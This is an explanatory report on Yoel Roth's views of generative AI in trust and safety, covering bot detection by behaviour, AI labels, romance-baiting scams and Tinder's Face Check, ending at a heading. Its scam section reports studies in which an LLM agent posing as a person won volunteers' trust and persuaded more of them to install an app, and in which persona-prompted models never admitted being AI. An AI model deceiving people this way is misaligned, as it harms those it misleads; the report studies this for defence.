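# Yoel Roth on generative AI and content moderation

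## Who Yoel Roth is and where he has spoken about AI

Yoel Roth works in and researches trust and safety, which involves setting rules for an online service's users and protecting them from abuse, fraud and manipulation. He led that work at Twitter until November 2022 and now leads it at Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and dozens of other dating apps. Interviewers and conference organisers increasingly ask him about generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. They ask whether it will flood online services with fake people and how much of a moderator's job it can take over. His answers are scattered across podcasts, panels and press interviews, as his long essays are about other subjects.

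### What a trust and safety team does

Much of the work is content moderation, which means deciding whether posts, messages and accounts break a service's rules, and acting on those that do. It starts with writing the rules, usually in two layers. In *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023), Roth recalls that Twitter's public policy banned behaviour that harasses, intimidates or tries to degrade others. Moderators also followed an internal "three-insult rule", under which the company stepped in only after several mild insults, so that it would not have to intervene in every petty quarrel. Twitter had hundreds of such guidelines, and the public rarely saw them.

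Then the team has to find the violations. Users report some of them and software catches others. Lai and Roth (2024) describe two basic tools in *Online Safety and the "Great Decentralization"*. One compares new uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. The other automatically restricts links to spam and phishing sites. Many federated platforms (social networks made of separately run servers that exchange posts) have neither, and their moderators often screen posts one by one.

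Next, a person reviews the case by comparing it with the rule. Roth told Poynter (2023) that for Donald Trump's account, a team assessed posts against the written policies and wrote a recommendation, which several other people reviewed before anyone acted. Ordinary posts don't get this level of review. Roth's organisation at Twitter had about 220 people, and those who wrote policy were a tiny fraction of everyone doing trust and safety work. There were thousands of frontline moderators, many of them employed by contracting firms around the world. Meta alone acted on nearly 2.2 billion accounts and pieces of content in the first quarter of 2023, too many for careful deliberation in all but a few cases.

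The available moderation actions range from mild to severe, and Twitter used most of them on Trump. In May 2020 the company put a fact-checking label on one of his tweets for the first time. Between election day that year and 6 January 2021 it moderated more than 140 of his posts. On 6 January it made him delete three posts and serve a timeout, and on 8 January it banned him. Roth had wanted to ban him on 6 January, but colleagues overruled him.

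The last steps are appeals and explanations. A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal, and in a few prominent cases Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel the company set up in 2020, hears the dispute. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain to users how they reached a decision. Roth says that for years, when anyone else asked, Twitter usually replied that it did not comment on individual accounts.

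On EqualAI's podcast *Yoel Roth on The Future of Trust & Safety*, Roth sorted harms into five categories: physical, emotional, informational, economic and societal. Cases from elsewhere in his career suggest what each might cover. In August 2022, the Twitter account Libs of TikTok posted false claims about hospitals that treat transgender children. The claims were plausibly an informational harm, the harassment of hospital staff that followed was emotional, and the bomb threats put people in physical danger. A dating company's fraud team deals with economic harm every day. Romance scams cost Americans $1.5 billion in a single year, according to Federal Trade Commission figures reported in *Congressional probe faults Match Group for failing to rein in dating app scams* (Greig, 2026). Societal harm might include social media feeding violence around Brazil's election, which Roth told Poynter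 was his great worry in his last weeks at Twitter.

The scheme classifies harms by their effect on people, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote the message, so it has no separate category for AI-made material. This is consistent with Roth's later interviews, in which he refused to treat every use of AI as abuse.

### Where generative AI enters the work

Generative AI makes it easier to produce the material that moderators must deal with. Tony Stubblebine, who runs the blogging platform Medium, said on Evan Henshaw-Plath's podcast *Revolution.Social* that the site became ten times busier after tools such as ChatGPT arrived, and that most of the extra writing was "slop". Medium used its human-run anti-spam systems against the new material. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, reports that scam compounds in Southeast Asia are rapidly adopting easily available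 AI tools to increase the scale and success of their schemes.

In *Detection Is One Part of the Stack*, a 2026 written interview with Ben Colman, Roth called it fairly self-evident that large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, converse and classify text, had "democratized" the means of manipulation at scale. He added that it was "still not obvious" that the predicted flood had come.

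Generative AI also affects how content is reviewed. A model that can write an insult can also recognise one, and *Twitter's former safety chief is helping women avoid harassment on Hinge and Tinder* (2025) reports that Match already uses AI to flag abusive messages on its apps. But Roth thinks generative AI has made review harder too. He told Colman that moderation assumes a human can at some point look at the evidence and decide, and that a human may not be able to do so with a well-made synthetic image.

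### From Twitter to Match Group

Roth took his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, his research there covered app stores, social networks and online dating, years before he worked for a dating app. He also criticised Facebook's and Apple's content rules for drawing overly fine distinctions, and has since admitted that he ended up drawing the same ones at Twitter.

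Roth joined Twitter in 2014 while in graduate school and went full time in 2015. By September 2019 he was head of site integrity, leading a team responsible for content moderation and election security. The job included tracing Russian accounts that had meddled in American politics, which did much to shape his interest in how accounts behave. It also made him a target after he personally applied the first fact-checking label to a Trump tweet. In the Oval Office, Trump then held up a newspaper cover with Roth's picture on it.

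Roth was Twitter's head of trust and safety when Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022. He stayed for about two weeks because he hoped to see the company through the American midterms and was worried about the election in Brazil, then quit. He then faced harassment so severe that several readers mentioned it when Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* collected their reasons for the field's silence. He also testified to the House Oversight Committee that Twitter had been wrong to restrict a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in 2020.

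For the next year or so he worked mainly as a researcher. He was a technology policy fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and a non-resident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The Carnegie Endowment's profile of him also lists him as co-director of its Trust and Safety Tooling Hub. By May 2024 he was vice president of trust and safety at Match Group, and Fortune (2024) interviewed him in that role about scam gangs. By April 2026 he was a senior vice president.

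Roth also sits on the board of EqualAI, an organisation that promotes responsible uses of AI. In May 2026 he became a founding member of the ethics committee of Reality Defender, a company that sells software for detecting deepfakes. Colman, the company's chief executive, says in *Detection Has a Power Problem. Meet Reality Defender's Ethics Committee* that he wants the members to push back on its products.

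### What he has said, and where

Most of the essays date from before or just after Roth's move to Match. His July 2023 Lawfare essay is about how platforms should explain their decisions and never mentions AI. His Tech Policy Press piece with Samantha Lai, a Carnegie analyst, is about the weak defences of federated platforms, not AI. It draws on their journal article, *Securing Federated Platforms* (2024), which compared such platforms' written policies and moderation tools. Another of these essays, in the New York Times, is about political pressure against platforms.

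His talks are more mixed in how much they deal with AI. At the 2025 SXSW festival in Austin, he joined Philip Martin of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a former FBI agent for *Swipe Left On Scammers*, a panel on fraud in general. His 57-minute appearance on *Revolution.Social* includes seven minutes on bots and inauthentic accounts (accounts that misrepresent who runs them or why) and an 85-second chapter titled "The Arms Race Against LLMs". He also spoke at a 2025 European conference on AI governance. His talk was titled "Do Bots Dream? Navigating Identity, Privacy and Authenticity in the Age of AI", according to his speaker profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

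The EqualAI episode of Miriam Vogel's podcast *In AI We Trust?* is undated, but it probably came out in about the second half of 2025 at the earliest. The podcast's episode list ran to 24 June 2025 without it, and the episode introduces Roth as senior vice president, while the IAPP still listed him as vice president in 2025.

The fullest recent conversation is Leong (2026), *How AI Is Rewriting the Future of Trust and Safety*, a 54-minute interview for the podcast Analyse Asia. In it, Roth predicts that moderators will become auditors of automated decisions.

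| Date | Where | Form | Main subject | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Poynter | Stage interview | Twitter, Trump and Musk | No |
| July 2023 | Lawfare (Roth) | Essay | Rules, discretion and public trust | No |
| May 2024 | Fortune | Press interview | Scam gangs | Not mainly |
| October 2024 | Tech Policy Press (Lai and Roth) | Essay | Safety on federated platforms | No |
| February 2025 | *Twitter's former safety chief is helping women avoid harassment* | Press article | Abusive messages on Tinder and Hinge | Yes, as a moderation tool |
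| March 2025 | SXSW | Panel | Online fraud | Not as such |
| 2025 | IAPP | Conference talk | Identity and authenticity | Yes |
| July 2025 | *Revolution.Social* (Henshaw-Plath) | Podcast | Twitter, bots, decentralised networks | One short chapter |
| Mid-2025 or later | EqualAI | Podcast | Running trust and safety; governing AI agents | Yes |
| April 2026 | Analyse Asia (Leong) | Podcast | Fraud, regulation, automated decisions | Yes |
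| May 2026 or soon after | Reality Defender (Colman) | Written interview | Deepfakes and detection | Yes |

Every entry that deals directly with AI dates from 2025 or later. Roth's writing as a fellow at Berkeley and Carnegie can show how he thinks about moderation, but applying it to generative AI is the reader's inference unless Roth has done so himself.

### His commercial interest

Roth made his statements about AI as a Match Group executive, and he often uses Match's own products as examples. The company markets itself partly on safety. Its chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, has said that safety and security are good for business, and on the EqualAI podcast Roth describes trust and safety as a source of growth rather than a cost.

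Match is under legal and political pressure on this subject. The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of "Accommodating Rapists"* (2025) reports on a civil suit in which the plaintiffs argue that the apps could remove serial rapists but don't. In October 2026 Congress's Joint Economic Committee published the results of a year-long investigation into scams on Match's services. Greig reports that the committee found that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors on Tinder and Hinge had matched with legitimate users in the first nine months of 2025. It also found that Match knew Tinder was more likely to show a bad actor's profile than a regular user's. An executive in Roth's position has reasons to stress what his company has built and to describe the problem as industry-wide.

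None of this makes him wrong, and he can see things that few outsiders can, such as a scam operation changing its methods from week to week. His account of how abusers work therefore deserves a good deal of credit, but his claims about how well a Match feature performs need independent figures to support them.

The tie to Reality Defender needs similar care. Roth told its chief executive that no single technology solves the problem of synthetic media and that bad actors adopt new tools erratically. Because those remarks go against the sponsor's interest, they carry more weight than his statement in the same interview that the company's technology is "a key part of a detection stack."

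Roth's earlier writing also has a slant, because he is often judging decisions he helped make. Reason's *A Former Twitter Executive's Highly Selective Concern About 'Coercive Influences'* accuses him of seeing coercion when Republicans criticise moderation but overlooking it when Democrats press platforms to suppress content. That criticism is about politics and the New York Times essay, and largely doesn't address his views on AI.

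## Why he looks at behaviour before content

Roth's central claim about generative AI is that a platform looking for manipulation should examine how accounts act before it examines what they post. He made this claim in July 2025 in the Revolution.Social podcast episode *Yoel Roth on Banning Trump, Battling Bots & the Difficult Job*. Most of the evidence for it comes from his years at Twitter.

### The arms-race argument

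Roth cited research from Stanford and said that a properly tuned LLM can be at least as convincing as a person on political subjects. If that is right, the quality of the writing no longer shows who or what produced a post. Clumsy English was once a clue that a post came from a foreign propaganda office or a spam program, but both can now produce fluent text at almost no cost.

A platform that sorts real posts from fake ones by their wording must improve its filters as fast as AI companies improve their models, because every new model changes the text that the filters have to recognise. Roth called this an "arms race against leading AI models". Few platforms have as much money or as many researchers as those companies.

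Roth would start with behavioural signals, which are evidence of how an account acts rather than what it says. His examples were one operator opening many accounts, software doing the posting, and activity at hours that suit a different time zone. Better-written posts don't remove these signals, because somebody still has to open and run the accounts.

Roth was probably thinking of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford paper about politics published on 1 July 2025, thirty days before the podcast. In three preregistered experiments, 4,829 Americans said how much they supported a policy before and after reading a short message. Some read an argument by an LLM, others read one by an ordinary person, and a control group read neutral text on another subject. The LLM's messages shifted opinion more than the neutral text did,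 even on polarised questions such as an assault weapons ban, and about as much as the human ones did. The Stanford Department of Sociology dates the fieldwork to late 2022 and names the models as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are very old by now.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), partly from Stanford, is another candidate. It compared GPT-3's articles with real foreign propaganda. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, against 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 could match the original when a fluent English speaker edited the prompts or picked the best outputs, which sounds more like Roth's "tuned" model.

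Neither experiment found that the model outperformed people, so the claim "or better" is unsupported by both. But the argument holds even if models only match people, and models have become more persuasive since then.

The gap between persuading readers and hiding the author is larger, because a text could change minds and still have a style that marks it as a machine's. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. They were also slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. That settles the matter for human readers of short posts. A software detector might still work, because it can pick up statistical patterns that people miss, although short posts give it little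 text to analyse.

Propagandists have already used these tools. *Generative propaganda* studied DC Weekly, a site in a state-backed disinformation campaign, before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles no less persuasive than the old ones.

### What he saw at Twitter

Roth distrusted content as evidence before ChatGPT existed. At Twitter he noticed that users had started calling each other bots during arguments, so he set up a daily sample of tweets in which one person replied to another with some version of "Whatever, bot." He told the podcast that he had gone through hundreds of these accusations and found none correct. In an earlier interview on Twitter's own blog, he said he had checked the accused accounts one by one for weeks, looking for automation, fakery or a link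 to a Russian campaign, and that "the number was zero."

Roth showed that ordinary users are very bad at identifying bots from a post they dislike. He didn't show that bots were rare, because his sample contained only people whom an opponent had accused during an argument. Twitter itself put false accounts at around 5%, and its software challenged between 5 and 10 million suspicious accounts every week. Roth also published no data from the exercise, and he would have counted any fake that passed his checks as a real person.

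He explained why in the same interview. Twitter assigned many newcomers a name followed by a string of digits, which other users took as a sign of a bot. People who wrote their names in Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew characters could end up with a meaningless handle in Roman letters. Some accounts that liked hundreds of tweets a day belonged to people who were housebound or wanted to thank everyone they read.

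Researchers could make a similar mistake. Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that tracked 600 accounts supposedly tied to Russian influence. Reason (2023) describes internal emails in which Roth concluded that it "falsely accuses" genuine users on the political right. In its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy defends the project as a sample of one network known for promoting pro-Kremlin narratives, and describes its exchanges with Roth's team as frank and constructive. Real people promote such narratives too, so a list that relies on what accounts say will tend to include them.

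The opposite error is to trust an account because its posts seem fine. In March 2016 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, retweeted two posts by @Crystal1Johnson, apparently a Black woman from New York. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that posed as Americans online, had invented her. Neither post contained anything for a fact-checker to correct. Morris (2017), in *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Retweeted Alleged Russian Troll Account*, describes them as upbeat, one about racial tolerance and the other celebrating the singer Rihanna.

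Roth told Revolution.Social that many of the Russian accounts his team identified "weren't posting lies." The Crystal Johnson account did link Hillary Clinton to the Ku Klux Klan and spread the false story that a Black woman wrote Shakespeare's plays. But a moderator who waited for a false post before acting would have left the account alone while it built an audience.

### How behaviour exposes an ordinary-looking account

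A moderator who reads only Crystal Johnson's Rihanna tweet sees a fan. The profile fits the tweet, and neither breaks a rule. But the company also has the details the account's owner gave when signing up. In *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, his written testimony to Congress, Roth (2023) recalled that accounts like this one had phone numbers that traced back to St Petersburg.

One Russian number proves little, since Russians live in New York. An investigator would look for other clues. Office hours of nine to six in St Petersburg run from one to ten in the morning in New York in winter, so a supposed New Yorker who posts mainly in that window is either a night owl or somewhere else. The investigator would then check whether other accounts share the phone number or device, and whether they promote each other's posts. (Only the phone numbers come from Roth's testimony; the other clues here illustrate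 the method.)

It takes several clues to identify fake accounts reliably. Suppose that 5% of accounts are fake, and that odd posting hours turn up in 90% of fake accounts and 5% of real ones (the last two rates are invented). Among 10,000 accounts, a platform using this clue alone would flag 450 fake accounts and 475 real ones, so it would punish more real users than fake ones. If it also requires a second, independent clue with the same error rates, 405 fake accounts and about 24 real ones remain, and 94% of the flagged accounts are fake. The gain is smaller when real users tend to show both clues together, as a frequent traveller might.

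Looking for automation would not have helped here, because people in Russia wrote these posts by hand, as a researcher explains in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*. Twitter therefore backed up its software with human investigators, who had to distinguish automated accounts from people paid to act like them, and both from real users with unusual habits. Automation alone did not break Twitter's rules either. Twitter's *Bot or not* (2020), a company post from Roth's time as head of site integrity, says that the rules "focus on behavior, not content" and welcomes harmless bots such as @tinycarebot. It also criticises outside bot-detection tools for relying on public details such as names, hashtags and tweet counts.

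### Who has the logs

The method depends on records that only the operator of a service holds, and on comparing them across the whole network. Large centralised companies can do this, but federated platforms mostly can't, for reasons Lai and Roth explain in their 2024 essay. A Mastodon administrator sees only their own server's logs. If a campaign opens two accounts on each of fifty servers, each administrator sees two unremarkable users, and nobody can see that the hundred accounts are linked. People who run small servers also lack the time and skill for these often technical investigations. The network is still growing more complicated, and c-base's *Nobody's fault, everyone's problem*, a conference talk listing, counts 42,000 providers running 72 kinds of software.

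Lai and Roth's main example is pravda.me, a Mastodon server with more than 17,000 active users in 2023. It ran from St Petersburg, according to its operators' metadata. While its public feed was still open, Lai and Roth found almost no human activity there. Some accounts posted headlines from Russian outlets such as RT and TASS, apparently automatically. Others posted only Bible verses or entries from a Russian dictionary. Clusters of apparent sockpuppets (fake accounts controlled by one operator) then amplified these posts to one another. Most accounts had fewer than ten followers.

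A Bible verse breaks no rule, so a content filter would pass much of this material. The pattern of posting and mutual promotion looks suspicious. But the case is more useful as an illustration than as a warning. Lai and Roth call the server clumsy and say it had found no real audience, and they spotted it from public information alone. A careful operator would spread the accounts over many servers. By October 2024 pravda.me had hidden its feed and user count, so even this easily found evidence was no longer public.

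They propose a shared hub that would pool data from many servers, pay for storage and computing, and employ analysts to follow persistent groups over time. An earlier paper, the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web Annex 5* (2023), had warned that such defences faced technical, financial and governance obstacles.

This approach poses a serious risk to privacy. A log that shows a supposed New Yorker typing in St Petersburg can also show where a dissident is hiding. Posting times can reveal when a person sleeps, and a phone number can tie an anonymous account to a legal name. Hackers can steal these records and governments can demand them, and a central hub would give both a single place to look. Many people chose federated networks to avoid this kind of data collection. In its own post, Twitter acknowledged that some users leave out a photo or location because exposure would put them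 at risk. Roth told Reality Defender in 2026 that fighting adversaries inevitably involves tradeoffs, and the first he named was between safety and privacy. He has not said publicly how long a small server should keep such logs or who should be allowed to read them, which makes his proposal hard to judge.

### Labels and detectors

Platforms can also tell users that a picture or text is artificial. Roth helped introduce one of the first policies of this kind, Twitter's rule on synthetic and manipulated media. He and Achuthan, a product manager, signed the February 2020 announcement, and Roth also presented the rule to reporters. It is unclear from the announcement who drafted the rule or made the final decisions, so it is safest to call Roth the rule's public co-author and the head of the team responsible for it.

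The rule asked whether someone had significantly altered or fabricated the media, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Twitter would generally remove a post that met all three conditions. It could label other altered media, warn people before they shared it, or stop recommending it. The company had gathered more than 6,500 responses to a draft. Nearly nine in ten people accepted warning labels, and 55% of American respondents accepted removing all misleading altered media.

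The rule covered conventional editing as well as AI. Roth said at the time that Twitter wanted to "look at the outcome", according to Sophos' *Twitter bans deepfakes but only those likely to cause harm*. His example was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which someone had slowed down without AI to make her seem drunk. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) reports Roth saying that Twitter would label the video and leave it up.

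Moderators judged deception by looking beyond the image to the accompanying text, the sharer's profile and any linked websites, which is close to Roth's later approach. But the procedure began with someone deciding that the media were fake, and Roth now says a human reviewer may be unable to make that judgement.

Other companies have had trouble at the same step. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reports that Meta put its "Made With AI" tag on photographs whose owners had only cropped or retouched them, then changed the wording to "AI Info". X, formerly Twitter, introduced a "Manipulated media" warning in January 2026. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, sees a wider move at Meta from removing such material to labelling it, which leaves more of the work to users.

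On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Roth (2025) posted that day that he was "genuinely baffled" by the claim that the system works, called the research "pretty mixed" and asked whether Meta would release data for outsiders to study. His post was not about AI labels, but it would be reasonable to ask for evidence that they work too.

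The Stanford group that ran the persuasion experiments also tested labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much they changed their opinion, how accurate they thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. A label might do more on a faked photograph, because knowing that the image is artificial undermines the claim it supports. For political argument, though, the study suggests that even a perfect detector with a visible label would leave most of the persuasion intact.

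Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. People and firms that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. These duties should make honest sources easier to recognise, but a propaganda office outside Europe can ignore them or run a downloadable model that adds no mark.

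An older essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, goes further than Roth and calls watermarking and detection answers to a "non-problem". It argues that AI makes disinformation easier to write, but that the hard part has always been getting it in front of people. This supports Roth's interest in accounts, since fake accounts are used to distribute it. But the essay recommends strengthening fact-checking, which would have missed many of the Russian accounts he described.

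Roth still thinks detectors have a role alongside other defences. This fits the arms-race argument if content is a poor place to start but still worth checking later, for instance when a suspicious account sends a video.

### Can AI imitate the behaviour too?

If AI can learn to write like a person, it can presumably learn to act like one. Posting hours are the easiest signal to fake, since anyone can schedule posts for a New York afternoon. Bots were adapting long before LLMs. According to the Social Science Research Council's review of the research, early studies used simple rules to identify bots, such as a high number of tweets, and bots then changed. One study in the review compared the 2016 and 2018 American elections and found that bots' activity had become more like that of humans.

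AI agents, which can operate an account and respond to what happens, could go much further. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of agents could keep up lasting identities and pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content. Their article is a forecast and doesn't measure how often anyone has used such groups. Still, it weakens Roth's claim considerably if behaviour means the rhythm of a single account's activity, because defenders who rely on that rhythm are in a second arms race against the same models.

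His case is stronger for signals that cost money to fake or come from coordination. A model can invent a thousand personalities, but each account may still need a working phone number, an internet connection that doesn't look shared, or a face if the service checks for one. The accounts also have to help each other to be of much use. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando and colleagues simulated an influence campaign run by AI agents. As the agents became better organised, their network grew denser and they amplified posts more nearly in unison. Telling them who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote. This suggests that such a campaign could easily run itself, but investigators look for dense, synchronised networks like these. An operator could order the agents to stay apart, but would probably lose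 some reach.

A platform's private logs also give the defender an advantage. An attacker can keep revising a draft until it passes a public AI-text detector, but can't see the logs and learns what the platform can detect with them mainly by losing accounts. Companies that keep such logs have this advantage, but a volunteer running one Mastodon server has very little of it.

Automation is also becoming a weaker sign of abuse as more real people let AI tools write and post for them. A platform that treated every automated account as hostile would make the same mistake as the users who replied "Whatever, bot" to their opponents, but on a larger scale.

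## Scams, fake profiles and proving that a user is real

Roth said on a panel at the SXSW festival in March 2025, "The newest scams aren't run by bots." According to Creative Collaboration's *Yoel Roth pushes for action on online scams* (2025), he blamed organised networks of people, often including victims of human trafficking. If people run the accounts, a dating app that looks only for automated ones will miss them.

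Roth already had reason to doubt detection tools. DatingNews reports from the same panel that Match's attempts to detect AI-generated images had underwhelming results, and that the company had decided to rely more on teaching users to recognize scams. Seven months later, Match was again promoting a technical measure, a compulsory video selfie.

### From first match to payment

Roth was describing romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds an emotional relationship over weeks before asking for money or an investment. They are also called "pig butchering", a name that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) avoid in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* because it dehumanises victims. The paper divides the scam into three stages: hook, line and sinker.

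In the hook, a worker contacts large numbers of people through dating profiles, social media or "wrong number" texts. In the first conversations, the worker finds out the target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who has little money, answers rarely or keeps expressing doubts. The team then encourages promising targets to move, supposedly for privacy, to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating company can't see the conversation.

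The line is the long middle stage of the scam, when the worker messages the target every day, mirrors their interests and gradually starts to mention investments. One trafficking survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it.

Once the target trusts this person, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist for the sinker. The specialist moves the victim to a fake trading site, where early gains look real and the victim can often withdraw a little money. The specialist then presses the victim to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw a larger sum, the site displays made-up fees, account freezes or system errors.

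An LLM can do most of the hook and the line, since both consist of scripted text. Syndicates keep the sinker for their best people because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general. A single division can't establish that, though insiders elsewhere described the same split between junior and senior staff.

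*New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (Shiel, 2026) cites Federal Trade Commission data showing that Americans reported losing $1.5 billion to romance scams in 2025. There were more than 70,000 reports, with an average loss of roughly $21,000. Roth said at SXSW that he had seen estimates that only 5–7% of scams get reported, so the true total is probably much higher.

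### Are people still doing the typing?

Gressel and colleagues provide the best test of Roth's claim. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior jobs such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to write replies to victims' messages, polish their own drafts, and translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. Face-swapping software for short "verification" video calls was also routine. A minority of operations were testing more automation, such as having one worker use LLMs to talk to several victims at once. Nobody described an LLM running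 the whole line stage or an entire scam. The main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models.

So Roth was right about who ran these scams when he spoke. But his contrast between bots and people doesn't fit well with workers who copy their replies from ChatGPT. The contrast may also soon be out of date, because Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police pressure on the compounds to push syndicates towards full automation. However, the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, not by random sampling, and people who have left a compound can only describe it as it was when they were there.

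The same researchers then tested whether an LLM could do the job. They told 22 volunteers they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp, texting with each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an LLM agent that made typing errors, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. It ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in support.

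The volunteers trusted the LLM more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% (about ten) complied with the LLM's request and 18% (about four) with the human's.

I would not put much weight on the exact gap, a cautious reader might say, and there are good grounds for that caution.

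The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the LLM recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. The humans were university staff who lacked a real scammer's months of practice. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than sending money. The finding about trust is more convincing because the volunteers' own messages support it. Both models are now several generations old, so repeating the study with current models would probably favour the LLM at least as strongly.

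Finally, Gressel and colleagues tested the safeguards that AI companies provide. They gave three companies' models a human persona and asked each one, in five different ways and 20 times per wording, whether it was an AI. The models never admitted it. The researchers also ran 250 synthetic week-long romance-baiting conversations through three commercial safety filters:

| Filter | Romance-baiting chats flagged | Correctly flagged | Tax scams flagged |
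|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

Every romance-baiting message that the filters flagged was innocent. One filter classified "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Two of the three filters look for toxic language rather than fraud, so their failure is unsurprising. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. A romance-baiting scammer is kind to the victim for weeks, so a filter that checks one message at a time has no harmful language to detect.

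This supports Roth's preference for behavioural signals over content, but human scammers make those signals harder to read because a person still runs the account and sends the messages, even when ChatGPT has drafted them. The dating company also sees little after the hook, so its best opportunity to act is when the account opens.

### How Face Check works

Tinder requires new users to take a test called Face Check. *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*, a January 2026 article from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, describes the procedure. The user records a short video selfie and follows instructions such as turning their head or changing expression. Software then checks whether a real person is in front of the camera (a liveness check) and compares the face in the video with the profile photos. If an account fails, Tinder may send it to a reviewer or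 restrict what it can do.

The system also looks for duplicate accounts. Match Group's October 2025 press release, *Tinder to Expand Facial Verification Feature Across the U.S*, says that Tinder deletes the video soon after review but keeps an encrypted "face map and face vector". A face vector is a list of numbers that software calculates from an image, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. When someone joins, Tinder can compare their list with stored lists to check whether that face already has an account or a ban.

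Searching for duplicates is harder than matching a selfie to a profile. Suppose, for illustration, that two strangers' faces have a one-in-a-million chance of being confused. Comparing a selfie with one person's photos would almost never produce a false match, but searching ten million stored faces would produce ten on average. A company can require a closer match, but it will then miss some people who have come back.

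Tinder needed a search like this. The Markup reports that as late as February 2025, testers posing as banned users could easily rejoin without changing their name, birthday or profile photo.

### Roth's case for it, and the 60% figure

Roth has called Face Check perhaps the "most measurably impactful" safety feature of his career. The best argument for it is the weakness of Tinder's older selfie check. In a letter to Match's chief executive, Senators Hassan and Blackburn (2025) quote Roth admitting at SXSW that the older check was "pretty simple for a human to pass." Match had received thousands of selfies with similar backgrounds, which probably came from a scam compound. The senators also quote an expert who warned that users could verify themselves with pictures other than those on their profiles.

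Face Check makes both tricks harder. If the duplicate search works, a compound with 300 workers should be able to run at most 300 accounts. Each worker also has to look like the person in the photos, which rules out most stolen pictures of models. Tinder gets these benefits without having to detect AI-generated photos, a task at which Match's earlier tools had disappointed.

Match reports that users' "exposure to bad actors" fell by more than 60%. This figure, based on a weighted random sample of profile views, measures how often users see a bad actor's profile. It doesn't count victims or money lost. Match can only count the bad actors it identifies, so a scammer who passes the check and escapes later detection would make the result look better than it is.

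GASA also attributes the fall to Face Check "combined with other safety initiatives", which makes it hard to say how much the selfie achieved alone. User reports of bad actors fell less, by just over 40%. Match told congressional investigators that pilots of Face Check had cut American users' interactions with scam accounts by 70%, Greig reports. These results all come from a company with a commercial interest in them. Still, the declines are all large, and a compulsory face test probably has some effect on people who run dozens of fake profiles.

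Face Check can establish that a live person sat in front of the camera and that their face matches the profile, but not that the person means well. A trafficked worker could pass with their own face and photos, and so could a willing accomplice. Face Check also can't show who writes the messages, since somebody could verify an account honestly and then let a team of scammers or an LLM write them.

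### Privacy, verified fakes and World

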